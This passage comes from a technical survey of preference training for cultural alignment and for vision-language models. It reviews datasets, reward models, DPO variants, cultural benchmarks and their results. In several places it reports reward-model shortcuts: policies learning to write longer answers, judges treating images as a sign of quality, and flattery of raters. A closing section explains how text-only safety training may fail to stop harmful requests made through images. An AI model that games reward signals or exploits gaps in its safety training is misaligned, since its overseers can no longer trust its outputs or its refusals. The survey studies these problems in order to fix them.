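| Gemma2-9B | Arab | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arab | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Arab | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Mistral-7B | Arab | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

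CARE improved every model on both cultures, but in Arabic, training on general data produced much of the same gain, and for Llama all of it. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the models giving better answers overall. The strongest evidence for culture-specific data is Llama's Chinese score, which rose by 1.1 points with CARE and 0.4 with general data.

Giving a model a role to play, a technique related to cultural prompting, sometimes worked as well as training on CARE. With a role, Qwen scored 7.94 on Chinese questions without that training, higher than the trained model scored with an ordinary prompt. The same technique slightly lowered Gemma's Chinese score.

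Preference training also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. CARE raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 3.11. A version of the same model that other developers had trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69 before CARE and 6.01 after. If a model knows little about a culture, training it on more text in that culture's language may help far more than adding raters.

The main objection to CARE is that only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people rated the answers. Another nine people each rated the answers to 75 questions and mostly agreed with the original raters. But people can agree because they share a background, such as being educated and having lived abroad. Native speakers also don't know everything about their culture. They said they knew the answers to 71% of the Chinese test questions, 74% of the Arab ones and 63% of the Japanese ones without looking them up.

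### Twenty-two Arab countries

Two raters can't represent the whole Arab world, where customs vary considerably. Couples can hold hands in public in parts of Tunisia, for example, but guidance for Egypt advises against it. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArabPref, a dataset that covers all 22 members of the Arab League. It has 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic. Each pair contrasts a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one in a named country, on matters such as food, dress or business meetings.

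This dataset is much larger than CARE, but its preferences come from texts instead of ratings. The researchers gathered descriptions in English from sources such as travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn them into preference pairs. Travel advice tells visitors how to avoid giving offence, so it may describe stricter or simpler manners than local people use with one another.

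Forty annotators, nearly all living in the countries concerned, checked the test data and rejected about 15% of the English candidates they reviewed. The paper describes these checks only for the test data. If the training pairs are of similar quality, roughly one in seven would fail the same check.

Training on ArabPref with DPO improved free-form answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The average score of Jais, a seven-billion-parameter model adapted for Arabic, rose from 3.54 to 4.31 out of 5 in Arabic. A Qwen model of the same size improved from 3.69 to 4.41 in English but only from 3.98 to 4.02 in Arabic.

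Results were less encouraging on a multiple-choice test whose wrong options included behaviour from other Arab countries, so a correct answer depended on differences between, say, Oman and Syria. ArabPref raised Jais's Arabic score from 39.4% to 40.2% and Qwen's from 57.6% to 58.0%. With 992 questions, gains this small could easily be due to chance. The English gains were larger, at 3.0 and 3.7 points. Training on CARE's Arabic data, which doesn't cover the 22 countries systematically, raised Jais's Arabic score by 6.2 points.

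The models may therefore have learned to write in a way the judge considers suitable for an Arab reader, without learning much about how the countries differ. Using a larger model is a more reliable way to get that knowledge. Without special training, GPT-5.4 scored 79% in English and 76% in Arabic.

### Learning from a country's disagreements

People in Chile like most of the same things in an answer as people elsewhere. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCPO, a method that aims to isolate the preferences that differ. It starts from a "global" reward model trained on general data and adapts it separately to each of seven countries in the PRISM dataset: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

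The method first discards comparisons that the global model would already have predicted. In the basic version, it keeps only those where a country's rater chose the answer that the global model scored lower. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight:

weight = min(1, exp((r₀(winner) − r₀(loser)) / T))

Here r₀ is the global model's score, the winner is the answer that the local rater chose, and T controls how steeply the weights fall. With T = 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.61 if the global model scored the loser half a point higher than the winner, and 0.05 if it scored the loser three points higher. The reward model therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements with the mainstream, and strong ones have little effect.

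Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this weighting. A choice that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and it may also favour harmful content. But the strongest disagreements could equally be the most important cultural differences. If the global model predicts with high confidence that people will prefer a reply to a bereaved man that avoids religion, but raters in some country consistently want a prayer, the weighting would reduce the influence of the preference that the developer set out to learn.

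The table shows how often, on average, reward models adapted from a small global model agreed with raters in the seven countries. The last column covers only the choices that contradict the global model.

| Training comparisons | All choices | Choices that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All from the country | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
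| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training on unweighted disagreements made the reward model less accurate than chance. Every example contradicted the mainstream, so the model probably learned to reverse mainstream judgments, including ones that Chileans and Canadians share. Weighting the examples fixed this problem. SCPO's selection of comparisons also did better than a random selection of the same size, weighted in the same way, so the choice of comparisons seems to matter.

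The paper's headline gain of up to seven points is for Mexico. On average, the tuned version beat ordinary training on all of a country's comparisons by 1.3 points. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent global model, the best version gained 0.15 points, and the full method with filtering did worse than ordinary training. The tuned version still matched the global model's choice in 71% of cases where local raters disagreed with that choice. The researchers wouldn't count this as a failure, because they regard a high rate of agreement with local raters in those cases as a possible sign of bias, but it means the tuned version didn't learn most of a country's distinctive choices.

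The samples are also small. The researchers required more than 20 participants per country and kept 15% of them for testing, so a country that barely qualified would have had about three people in its test set. All the conversations were in English, so they provide little evidence of what people in Chile or Mexico want in Spanish. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that treating a country as a single culture can hide its minorities. They add that someone could use the same technique to tailor propaganda to a country.

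Flattery is another risk of learning from a group's ratings. If Mexican raters give higher marks to answers that praise Mexico, an accurate model of their ratings will do the same, and this will raise its score on a test of agreement with the raters.

*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model for each of five countries. It uses the Community Alignment dataset, which was built with negatively correlated sampling so that the candidate answers express different values. For each comparison, another model draws on psychological theories of personality, values and morality to explain why someone of the annotator's age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning might have chosen the winning answer. DPO uses this explanation as context for the answers but does not train the country's model to reproduce it.

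The resulting models matched each country's answers to questionnaires and questions about norms better than the alternatives did, with an average relative gain of 8.6% over the best one. CultureLLM, a model trained on survey data, did worse overall than an untuned Llama model for the United States, India and Brazil. This suggests that copying survey answers is a poor way to teach a model how a population thinks. However, a model generated the explanations in *PALMs* without anyone asking the raters for their reasons, and a model that has to explain a choice by someone's age and ethnicity will readily produce a stereotype.

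### Protecting the worst-served group

A company that offers one model to everyone might instead try to ensure that no group does too badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* gives a theoretical reason to do this by proving that, under certain assumptions, a group loses at least a certain amount when training uses a single reward for everyone. This minimum loss is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for those that make up a smaller share of the raters.

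The method it proposes learns several reward models. The algorithm alternates between assigning raters to groups and fitting a reward model to each group's choices. Groups therefore emerge from what people prefer and needn't correspond to countries. The language model then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over p: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

This is the standard objective, except that r_u is the reward for group u and the minimum selects the lowest group average reward. *MPO* (2025) contrasts it with a weighted sum of rewards, which requires the developer to fix the weights in advance.

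In the earlier example, two groups disagree about two answers. Group A makes up 70% of users and prefers answer 1 in 90% of comparisons, while group B prefers it in 10%. Each group's rewards for the two answers are about 2.2 points apart, in opposite directions. If the developer centres each group's rewards on zero, group A's are +1.1 for answer 1 and −1.1 for answer 2, and group B's are the reverse. With a balanced reference model, the best policy gives each answer half the time.

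Half the users in each group then get the answer they prefer. Under standard training with β = 0.1, 90% of group A and 10% of group B did. Group B, the worst-served group, gains 40 percentage points, while the average across all users falls from 66% to 50%. Whether this is fairer depends on how much extra weight a developer gives to the worst-served group.

The result also depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each group's rewards. Adding three points to all of group A's rewards wouldn't change any prediction about its choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. But group B would then always have the lower average, and with the same β the model would give answer 2 almost every time. The max-min rule requires a common scale for how satisfied different groups are, and comparisons between answers don't provide one.

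Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing groups' losses instead of their rewards. The loss for group g, written L_g(p), is the ordinary DPO loss averaged over that group's comparisons. Training seeks the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

minimise over p: max over groups g of L_g(p)

The algorithm gives every group a weight and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. It multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's loss, which shifts weight toward groups with high losses, and then adjusts the model using the new weights. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, one update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 35% and 65%. Weight keeps shifting toward the second group for as long as its loss stays higher.

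The prompt also states the user's group, so the model can learn to give different groups different answers instead of a compromise. The extra weight then mainly helps groups with little data or with preferences that are hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on global opinion data and report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller gaps between groups. They also warn that the method may be too conservative and lower average performance.

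An algorithm that shifts weight to groups with high losses can keep shifting it to a group whose members disagree, even when no model could reduce that group's loss further. If the members split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring the group's loss below 0.69, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 90–10 is 0.33. A national group that contains several cultures could easily be divided in this way.

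Neither version accounts for whether a group's preferences deserve protection. If the worst-served group dislikes any answer that treats gay people as equals, the max-min rule would move the model towards that group's preferences, just as it would for a linguistic minority that gets poor medical advice. Before the calculation begins, someone has to decide which preferences deserve protection and which groups to count, because the rule doesn't protect a minority within a group.

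### Rewards based on stated norms

A developer can write down a society's norms and reward a model for following them, instead of learning what people want from their choices. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 62 questions from the World Values Survey on which majorities in different countries disagree, covering topics such as family duties, gender roles and work. It turns each country's most common answer into a statement. For example, one statement for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

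During training, a small Qwen model with three billion parameters answers a question for a given country. GPT-4o mini compares the answer with the country's norms on that subject and gives it a reward:

- +1 if the answer supports at least one norm
- −1 if it contradicts any norm, whatever else it says
- 0 if it is unrelated or evasive

The researchers trained models for nine countries, separately and together. Training a model for Iraq raised its similarity to Iraqi survey answers from 71 to 86 out of 100, compared with 75 for supervised fine-tuning. Since the training norms also come from the World Values Survey, this partly tests whether the model learned what it was trained on.

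Results on a different task, recognising offensive or hateful text in the local languages, are better evidence. The model trained on all nine countries together scored 46 in countries with few language resources and 49 in those with many, up from 40 and 42. The gains were uneven, and the score for Bangladesh fell slightly. GPT-4o also rated CultureRL's open-ended answers higher in most cultures, but the researchers had given it the same kind of norm statements to judge by.

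Under the scoring rule, an answer that presents the majority's view fairly and then mentions that some people disagree risks a score of −1, because any contradiction overrides the rest of the answer. One example in the paper shows how this can affect a model's answers. Someone asks whether they would still be responsible for a relative's care home or funeral costs after cutting off their family completely. The version trained for Iraq answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned version's answer acknowledges that the person may feel conflicted and offers considerations.

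Most Iraqis might well agree with the first answer. But someone who has cut off their family already knows what most people around them think, and may have done so because of violence. Following the norm here means siding with the majority against the person who asked.

The same rule could entrench harmful norms. If most survey respondents in a country said that men have more right to a job than women, and the developer kept that question, training would reward the model for agreeing and penalize it for saying that women have equal rights. Zhao and colleagues chose questions that were relevant to culture and on which countries differed, but they don't describe checking whether a norm harms anyone. A developer could remove harmful norms, but would need a standard from outside the survey to identify them.

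### Rewards for noticing unstated norms

People asking for advice seldom state the cultural norm that matters. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for such cases in *CRISP*. They collected about 1,600 norms from three existing datasets and had language models write scenarios in which a norm applies but isn't mentioned. Another step had one model try to infer the norm from the scenario alone. If the text gave the norm away or the model couldn't infer it, other models revised the scenario, or it was eventually discarded. This produced 4,192 questions about 19 cultures.

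In one scenario, colleagues in a German workplace give someone a farewell present. According to the dataset, the recipient should open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a reply that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private. That is equally polite and is the documented custom in Indonesia, but not in Germany. The CRISP reward model preferred the reply that followed the German custom.

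Yuan and colleagues tested reward models by having each one choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model. On a separate benchmark, CultureForest, random choice scored 56.9 and CRISP, which has four billion parameters, scored 60.2. All seven general reward models scored below random choice, including one with 70 billion parameters, which scored 55.4. This is stronger evidence than a low quiz score because it shows that a reward model that works well in general can make a chatbot's cultural advice worse.

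For training, they added a second reward. Another model estimates the probability that the reply and its reasoning are grounded in the relevant norm, and the total is:

total reward = cultural score + λ × probability that the answer is grounded in the norm

The cultural score is the CRISP reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second part. With both parts, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 3.27 to 3.86 out of 5 on the researchers' own test and from 56.2 to 60.3 on CultureForest. An eight-billion-parameter version also improved on the researchers' test but fell from 60.1 to 58.8 on CultureForest, a drop the researchers attribute mainly to badly formatted output.

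The model improved mostly in scenarios where it had initially missed the norm. Training with the cultural reward alone made its answers worse where it had already identified the norm clearly, and adding the second reward only partly prevented this.

A language model, rather than German or Indonesian raters, scored the answers used to train CRISP. It was given the relevant norm, and the researchers converted its scores into comparisons. Human annotators agreed with such scores about as well as they agreed with one another, so the judge probably applies the norms competently. But if a norm in the source data is outdated or holds only in some families, the judge will still score answers by it. The prompt also names the culture, so the model still doesn't have to work out whether the norm applies to a particular user. Yuan and colleagues warn against using the reward model to make assumptions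 about how individuals behave.

### Asking the public about the rules

All these methods leave researchers to decide whose preferences or norms count. A company can instead ask the public what rules its model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with wide support into a constitution, and Anthropic used AI judgments to train a small model to follow it.

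Roughly half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

The experiment shows that a company can train a model on publicly chosen rules. Because the participants all lived in one country, it does not show that people from different cultures would choose the same rules. The organisers also left out proposals that divided the participants. If the participants came from many countries, this procedure would tend to keep general principles that nearly everyone accepts, much like the minimum of shared rights that Donnelly defends. It would help little with questions on which cultures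 differ, such as whether to mention prayer to a grieving stranger.

In 2025, as part of a project it calls collective alignment, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of its rules and declined or postponed other changes.

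Rankings of concrete answers reveal disagreements that a vote on general principles can hide. Two people may both endorse "respect the user's beliefs" and still want different replies about a dead parent. But a sample of 1,000 people spread over many countries includes too few from each to represent its regions, religions and minorities. In both projects, the company made the final decisions, so the public could advise on the rules but not enforce them.

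## Preference training when the answer depends on an image

When a user attaches a photograph to a question, the better answer depends on what the photograph shows as well as on how the answer reads. But in several widely used preference datasets, a model can usually identify the better answer from its wording alone, so training can appear to succeed while teaching the model little about images.

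Most of the evidence comes from small open models, in which standard preference training improves conversation more than accuracy about the image, though changes to the training objective and data help.

### How a picture becomes input

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A vision-language model also converts pictures into vectors of the same kind. LLaVA, an early open model, does this in two steps. A separately trained network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. A further layer then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors, so that the model can process them together with the question. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of LLaVA, the larger of which takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels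 and divides them into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels.

Developers usually train a multimodal model first on captioned pictures and then, in supervised fine-tuning, on example conversations about pictures. Preference training should come next, but *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most multimodal models of the time had not received it. One exception was Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers applied DPO to data with and without images.

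Adding an image hardly changes the mathematics. The reward becomes r(m, x, y), where m is the image, and the model's probability for an answer becomes p(y | m, x). The formulas don't require either quantity to vary with m.

### What raters have to check

Suppose someone photographs a bottle and asks, "My host doesn't drink. Can I take this to dinner?" A considerate, well-written reply is useless if it mistakes grape juice for wine. The rater therefore has to judge whether an answer is accurate about the picture as well as whether it is considerate and well written, and an answer that is better written than another may be less accurate.

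Sun and colleagues told raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the picture or real-world knowledge doesn't support, and to consider helpfulness only to break a tie. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three people first judge whether each answer was correct and then say which they preferred. The test can therefore compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, or two equally correct answers that differ in appeal.

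In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked raters to score answers separately on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then rank them overall and give reasons. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If all the answers were poor, the raters wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they added deliberate mistakes to one to make it worse than the rest.

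### Early attempts to stop models inventing things

Sun and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000, fitted a reward model to them and optimised against it with PPO. To measure hallucination, they wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen because an earlier LLaVA model had answered them with false claims. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 6.

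Better fine-tuning data raised the seven-billion-parameter model's MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 1.8. Ordinary RLHF then made the model better at conversation but left the score at 1.8. The model had learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more accurate. The researchers then gave the reward model written captions of each picture to check answers against, and penalised both long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The score rose to 2.1, a smaller gain than the one from better fine-tuning data, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

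In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked raters to correct errors in answers rather than rank the answers. They thought ranking was the wrong task because, if one long description gets the time on a clock wrong and another adds a person who isn't in the image, it isn't obvious which is worse. They collected 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. The preferred answer in each pair is the rejected one with its mistakes fixed, so the two share most of their wording. A modified version of DPO then gave the corrected passages five times the weight of the rest.

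Human judges checked the trained model's answers to 146 questions. The share with errors about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the paper's headline relative reduction of 34.8%. The share with any kind of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, still above GPT-4V's 45.9%. Half of that improvement came from extra supervised fine-tuning on a human-labelled set of questions about pictures, which alone brought the share down to 65.1%. These models are long obsolete, but later researchers have reused the RLHF-V data and MMHal-Bench, and both have weaknesses that affect the later results.

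### Recognising the better answer without looking

Suppose a developer makes training pairs by adding false details to good answers. For the photograph of the bottle, the good answer is "Yes, that's grape juice, so it should be fine." The bad answer is the same sentence followed by "There is also a corkscrew beside the bottle." The photograph shows no corkscrew. A person would have to look at it to know that, but a model can identify the bad answer without using the photograph, because the extra sentence has nothing to do with the question.

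A reward model that deducts three points for any irrelevant detail would have a loss of 0.05 on this pair, compared with 0.69 for a guess. The pair would then do little to change the model, because the size of the correction it produces is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. The correction is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.05 when it is three points, so once the model relies on the verbal cue, the training signal for using the picture drops by about nine-tenths. If a later photograph does contain a corkscrew and the answer mentions it, the reward model will deduct points for a true statement.

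In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this an unconditional preference, because the model learns to prefer an answer whatever the image shows. The image still affects the trained model's answers. In the formula for the optimal model, the reference model's odds depend on the image, but the factor that multiplies them no longer does. For example, the reference model, given the photograph of grape juice, might assign "Yes, that's grape juice" ten times the probability of "No, that looks like wine." If training has taught a half-point preference for cautious replies, then with β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the second reply by about 148. The trained model would then call the juice wine about 15 times as often as it calls it juice.

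A dataset can keep a model from succeeding without the image by repeating the same question and the same two answers with a second photograph, this time of wine, so that the other answer wins. A model that scores only the text must give the same gap between the two answers' scores in both cases. Any gap that lowers its loss on one pair raises its loss on the other, so its average loss can't fall below 0.69 unless it uses the picture.

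Existing datasets are far from this ideal. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three of them, with and without the images, and tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. The table shows how often the models chose the preferred answer.

| Images removed from | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
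| Test pairs only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Training pairs only | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Both | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the pictures lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. Even the reward models trained with pictures lost only 2.8 points when tested without them, so they had relied mostly on text. POVID's rejected answers are made by inserting hallucinations into good ones, much as in the corkscrew example. Li and colleagues found that small changes to the wording could make a reward model trained on POVID choose the worse answer.

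The result for RLHF-V is more surprising, because its pairs differ only where someone corrected an error. Length is one cue, since the corrected answer is longer in 68% of pairs, but accuracy without images stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths. Another possible cue is that models tend to invent the same things. Yu, Yao and colleagues note that many models report a person in any picture of a street. A reward model could learn to give such common claims lower scores without seeing the image.

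The shortcuts fail on new data. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. On pairs whose wording misled a text-only reward model, the ordinary reward models were 39.5 points less accurate than on the rest. They then used the text-only model to find training pairs that wording couldn't explain and gave those pairs more weight, which raised accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5%. This method may also give more weight to mislabelled pairs, because they too look like pairs that wording can't explain.

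Wang and colleagues had already found signs of the same problem in language models trained directly with DPO. They trained Bunny, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons, once with the pictures and once without them. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without pictures did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

This result is striking but limited, because it comes from one small model, one set of comparisons and a test of 96 questions. Ordinary DPO with pictures raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the pictures could have caused. Li and colleagues' tests on three datasets are stronger evidence that most of what a model learns from the comparisons can come from text.

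### Comparing pictures instead of answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the picture changes. It takes the preferred answer a and asks the model to find it more probable, relative to the reference model, with the true picture m than with a corrupted picture m′:

−log σ(β log(p(a | m, x)/p₀(a | m, x)) − β log(p(a | m′, x)/p₀(a | m′, x)))

Both sides of the comparison have the same question and answer, so the model can't lower this loss by relying on wording. The corrupted picture is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. Using an unrelated picture instead worked less well, probably because it was too easy to tell apart from the original.

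mDPO's second addition addresses a weakness of DPO in general. DPO rewards only the difference between two answers, so the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The added term pushes the preferred answer's probability above its level in the reference model. The table shows how each addition affected Bunny. The Object HalBench test compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the picture.

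| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and probability term | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and picture comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both additions) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The picture comparison matters more than the probability term, but the gain from using both is larger than the sum of their separate gains. One reason may be that, without the probability term, a model can satisfy the picture comparison by making the answer less probable with both pictures, as long as the probability falls further with the corrupted one.

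About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the picture. Bunny's average score on these questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about the colour or shape of objects, both methods did worse than the model without preference training.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the MMHal-Bench scores. The GPT-4 judge doesn't see the picture and works instead from a list of objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination, but Yu, Yao and colleagues thought the lists were too incomplete for reliable verdicts and used human judges. The case for mDPO doesn't depend on GPT-4, though, because mDPO brought a large improvement on Object HalBench, and human experts judged its answers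 at least as good as DPO's on 89% of questions.

Some of the improvement may come from describing fewer objects. On another test, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of the objects in a picture before training and 67.4% after mDPO. But for a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 24.5%, while coverage hardly changed.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) raises a mathematical objection. The sum Z cancels in ordinary DPO, but it also depends on the picture, so comparing different pictures leaves a term β log Z(m, x) − β log Z(m′, x). mDPO and similar methods ignore this term. It doesn't change as the model trains, but it affects how large a correction each pair produces. The picture comparison is therefore a practical device, and the case for it rests on experiments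 rather than on the RLHF objective.

Later work has mostly refined the idea. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses several rejected pictures instead of one. *PEA-DPO* (2026) separates two faults that mDPO treated together. A model may respond in much the same way to the true and the corrupted picture, or it may not reliably answer correctly even with the true one. Fixing the second fault requires better perception, which a comparison with a corrupted picture may not provide. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (August 2026) still describes the imbalance between text and images as a central challenge for preference training.

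### More comparisons and better judges

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that more comparisons improved mDPO but not ordinary DPO. For MM-RLHF, a much larger test, more than 50 people spent two months on answers to about 30,000 questions about images and videos, producing over 120,000 comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the comparisons to train three small models with a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs of answers whose scores are far apart.

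LLaVA-OV-7B, the largest of the three, became much better at open-ended chat, with its win rate on one test rising from 15% to 37%. The researchers report notable improvements in hallucination, but these were small. The share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. On MMHal-Bench, the judge evidently liked the new answers better, since the average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with hallucinations stayed at 38.54%.

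The weights came from a reward model that writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. On a small test of 170 pairs, learning to write critiques raised by 17 percentage points the share of questions for which the model ordered every pair correctly. With critiques written by people, its accuracy reached about 90%. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be identifying what is wrong with an answer, since it can score well when people supply the critique.

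Newer general-purpose models are better judges but still unreliable. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs, the best judges of early 2025 chose the right answer 72% of the time and did worst on reasoning and safety. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 4,000 pairs, some of which involve generating or editing images. On this test, Gemini 3 Pro was right 75–80% of the time and GPT-5 averaged 72%. GPT-4o, which many studies use as a judge, averaged only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

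Hu and colleagues compare these figures with more than 90% for people, but the way they filtered the pairs makes the gap look larger than it is. For three of the four tasks, they discarded pairs on which nine AI judges nearly all agreed, which removed easy cases for the models. They also discarded pairs on which the human raters were divided, which removed hard cases for people.

Their most useful finding concerns reasoning problems, where some answers included sketches or other images and others were only text. Judges were 28 to 49 points more accurate when the better answer included images than when it was only text. The judges seem to have treated images as a sign of quality. Training against such a judge could teach a model to add needless images to its answers, much as Sun and colleagues' reward model taught their model to write long ones.

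*You Only Judge Once* (2026) tests whether a reward model can rank a whole set of answers instead of picking from pairs. For the test, people ranked eight models' answers to 240 prompts based on real users' questions about images. *Omni-Reward* tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, because most handle only the first two.

Another approach avoids reward models where possible. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, use a rule to check any answer that has a definite solution, such as a number read from a diagram, and a learned score for the rest. They add a reward for following the required format. Their model drifted towards answers that were too short, the opposite of the problem Sun and colleagues had, so they penalise any wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. Their best three-billion-parameter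 model improved by 9.5% on average and by 16% on mathematics.

Checking answers with a rule removes one kind of shortcut, because fluent prose doesn't affect the result. But the rule-checkable answers, which covered about three-quarters of the 21,192 training questions, were mostly in mathematics. If someone had labelled the photograph, a rule could check whether the bottle contains juice, but not whether juice is a suitable present. The developer therefore still needs somebody's judgment for most social advice.

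### Why refusals may not carry over to images

Developers also use preference training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses text alone. The model learns to refuse when it detects certain patterns in words. When the same content arrives in a picture, the vision encoder converts it into vectors that may not trigger a refusal. Because the training comparisons contained no pictures, they never corrected the model for answering such requests. Later fine-tuning on ordinary conversations about pictures could further weaken the model's tendency to refuse if hardly any of the examples contain a refusal.

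A caption that is friendly over one photograph can be a racial insult over another, and a model that learned to judge the caption alone will treat both alike. This is the same unconditional preference, but the consequences are more serious. AI judges may also miss such cases, since Yasunaga and colleagues found that most of them struggled to recognise toxic content in a test that included hateful memes.

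There is also reason to expect some transfer, because training on captions places pictures and words in a shared space. A model that has learned to avoid a subject in text may therefore recognise it in a photograph. MM-RLHF partly measures this with a safety test that has separate text and image scores for "not safe for work" material, usually meaning sexual or violent content. The table shows the rates of unsafe behaviour before and after training.

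| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 94.4% | 64.2% | 97.5% | 81.6% |
| InternVL2-1B | 89.0% | 27.1% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 60.4% | 10.6% | 80.1% | 24.2% |

After training, all three models were less safe with images than with text. The two smallest improved about two to four times as much on text as on images, while the largest improved slightly more on images. The training data included about 2,000 safety questions, many of them with pictures, so these figures measure learning from mixed data, and transfer from text alone could well be worse. The text and image items may also differ in difficulty, which would affect the comparison.

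All these training experiments used models built by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model. Some newer systems, including Google's Gemini family, learn from text, images and sound together from the start of pretraining. That might help refusals carry over from text to images, because vision isn't added to a finished language model. It wouldn't remove unconditional preferences, which arise when a model can succeed on the comparison data without the picture. Gemini 3 Pro's results as a judge show that it can evaluate answers about images better than its predecessors, but not how much its own preference training depended on images. A developer could measure that dependence by repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment on a large model and removing the pictures from its comparisons.

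## Cultural fairness when the input is an image, speech or video

A photograph or recording can tell a model where someone is and where they come from, which a typed question often leaves out. The model may misread this information, or treat the user differently because of it. With images and video, there are four main ways to fail:

- **Not recognising an object or rite.** A user photographs a youtiao, a stick of fried dough eaten in China, and the model calls it a churro.
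- **Describing only what one culture finds worth mentioning.** A photograph shows a woman serving dinner to her relatives. The model describes the woman and leaves out who is sitting where, which some viewers would mention first.
- **Misjudging a gesture or dress.** A traveller sends a picture of crossed fingers and asks whether he can use the gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. The model says yes, although the gesture can be obscene there, especially towards women.
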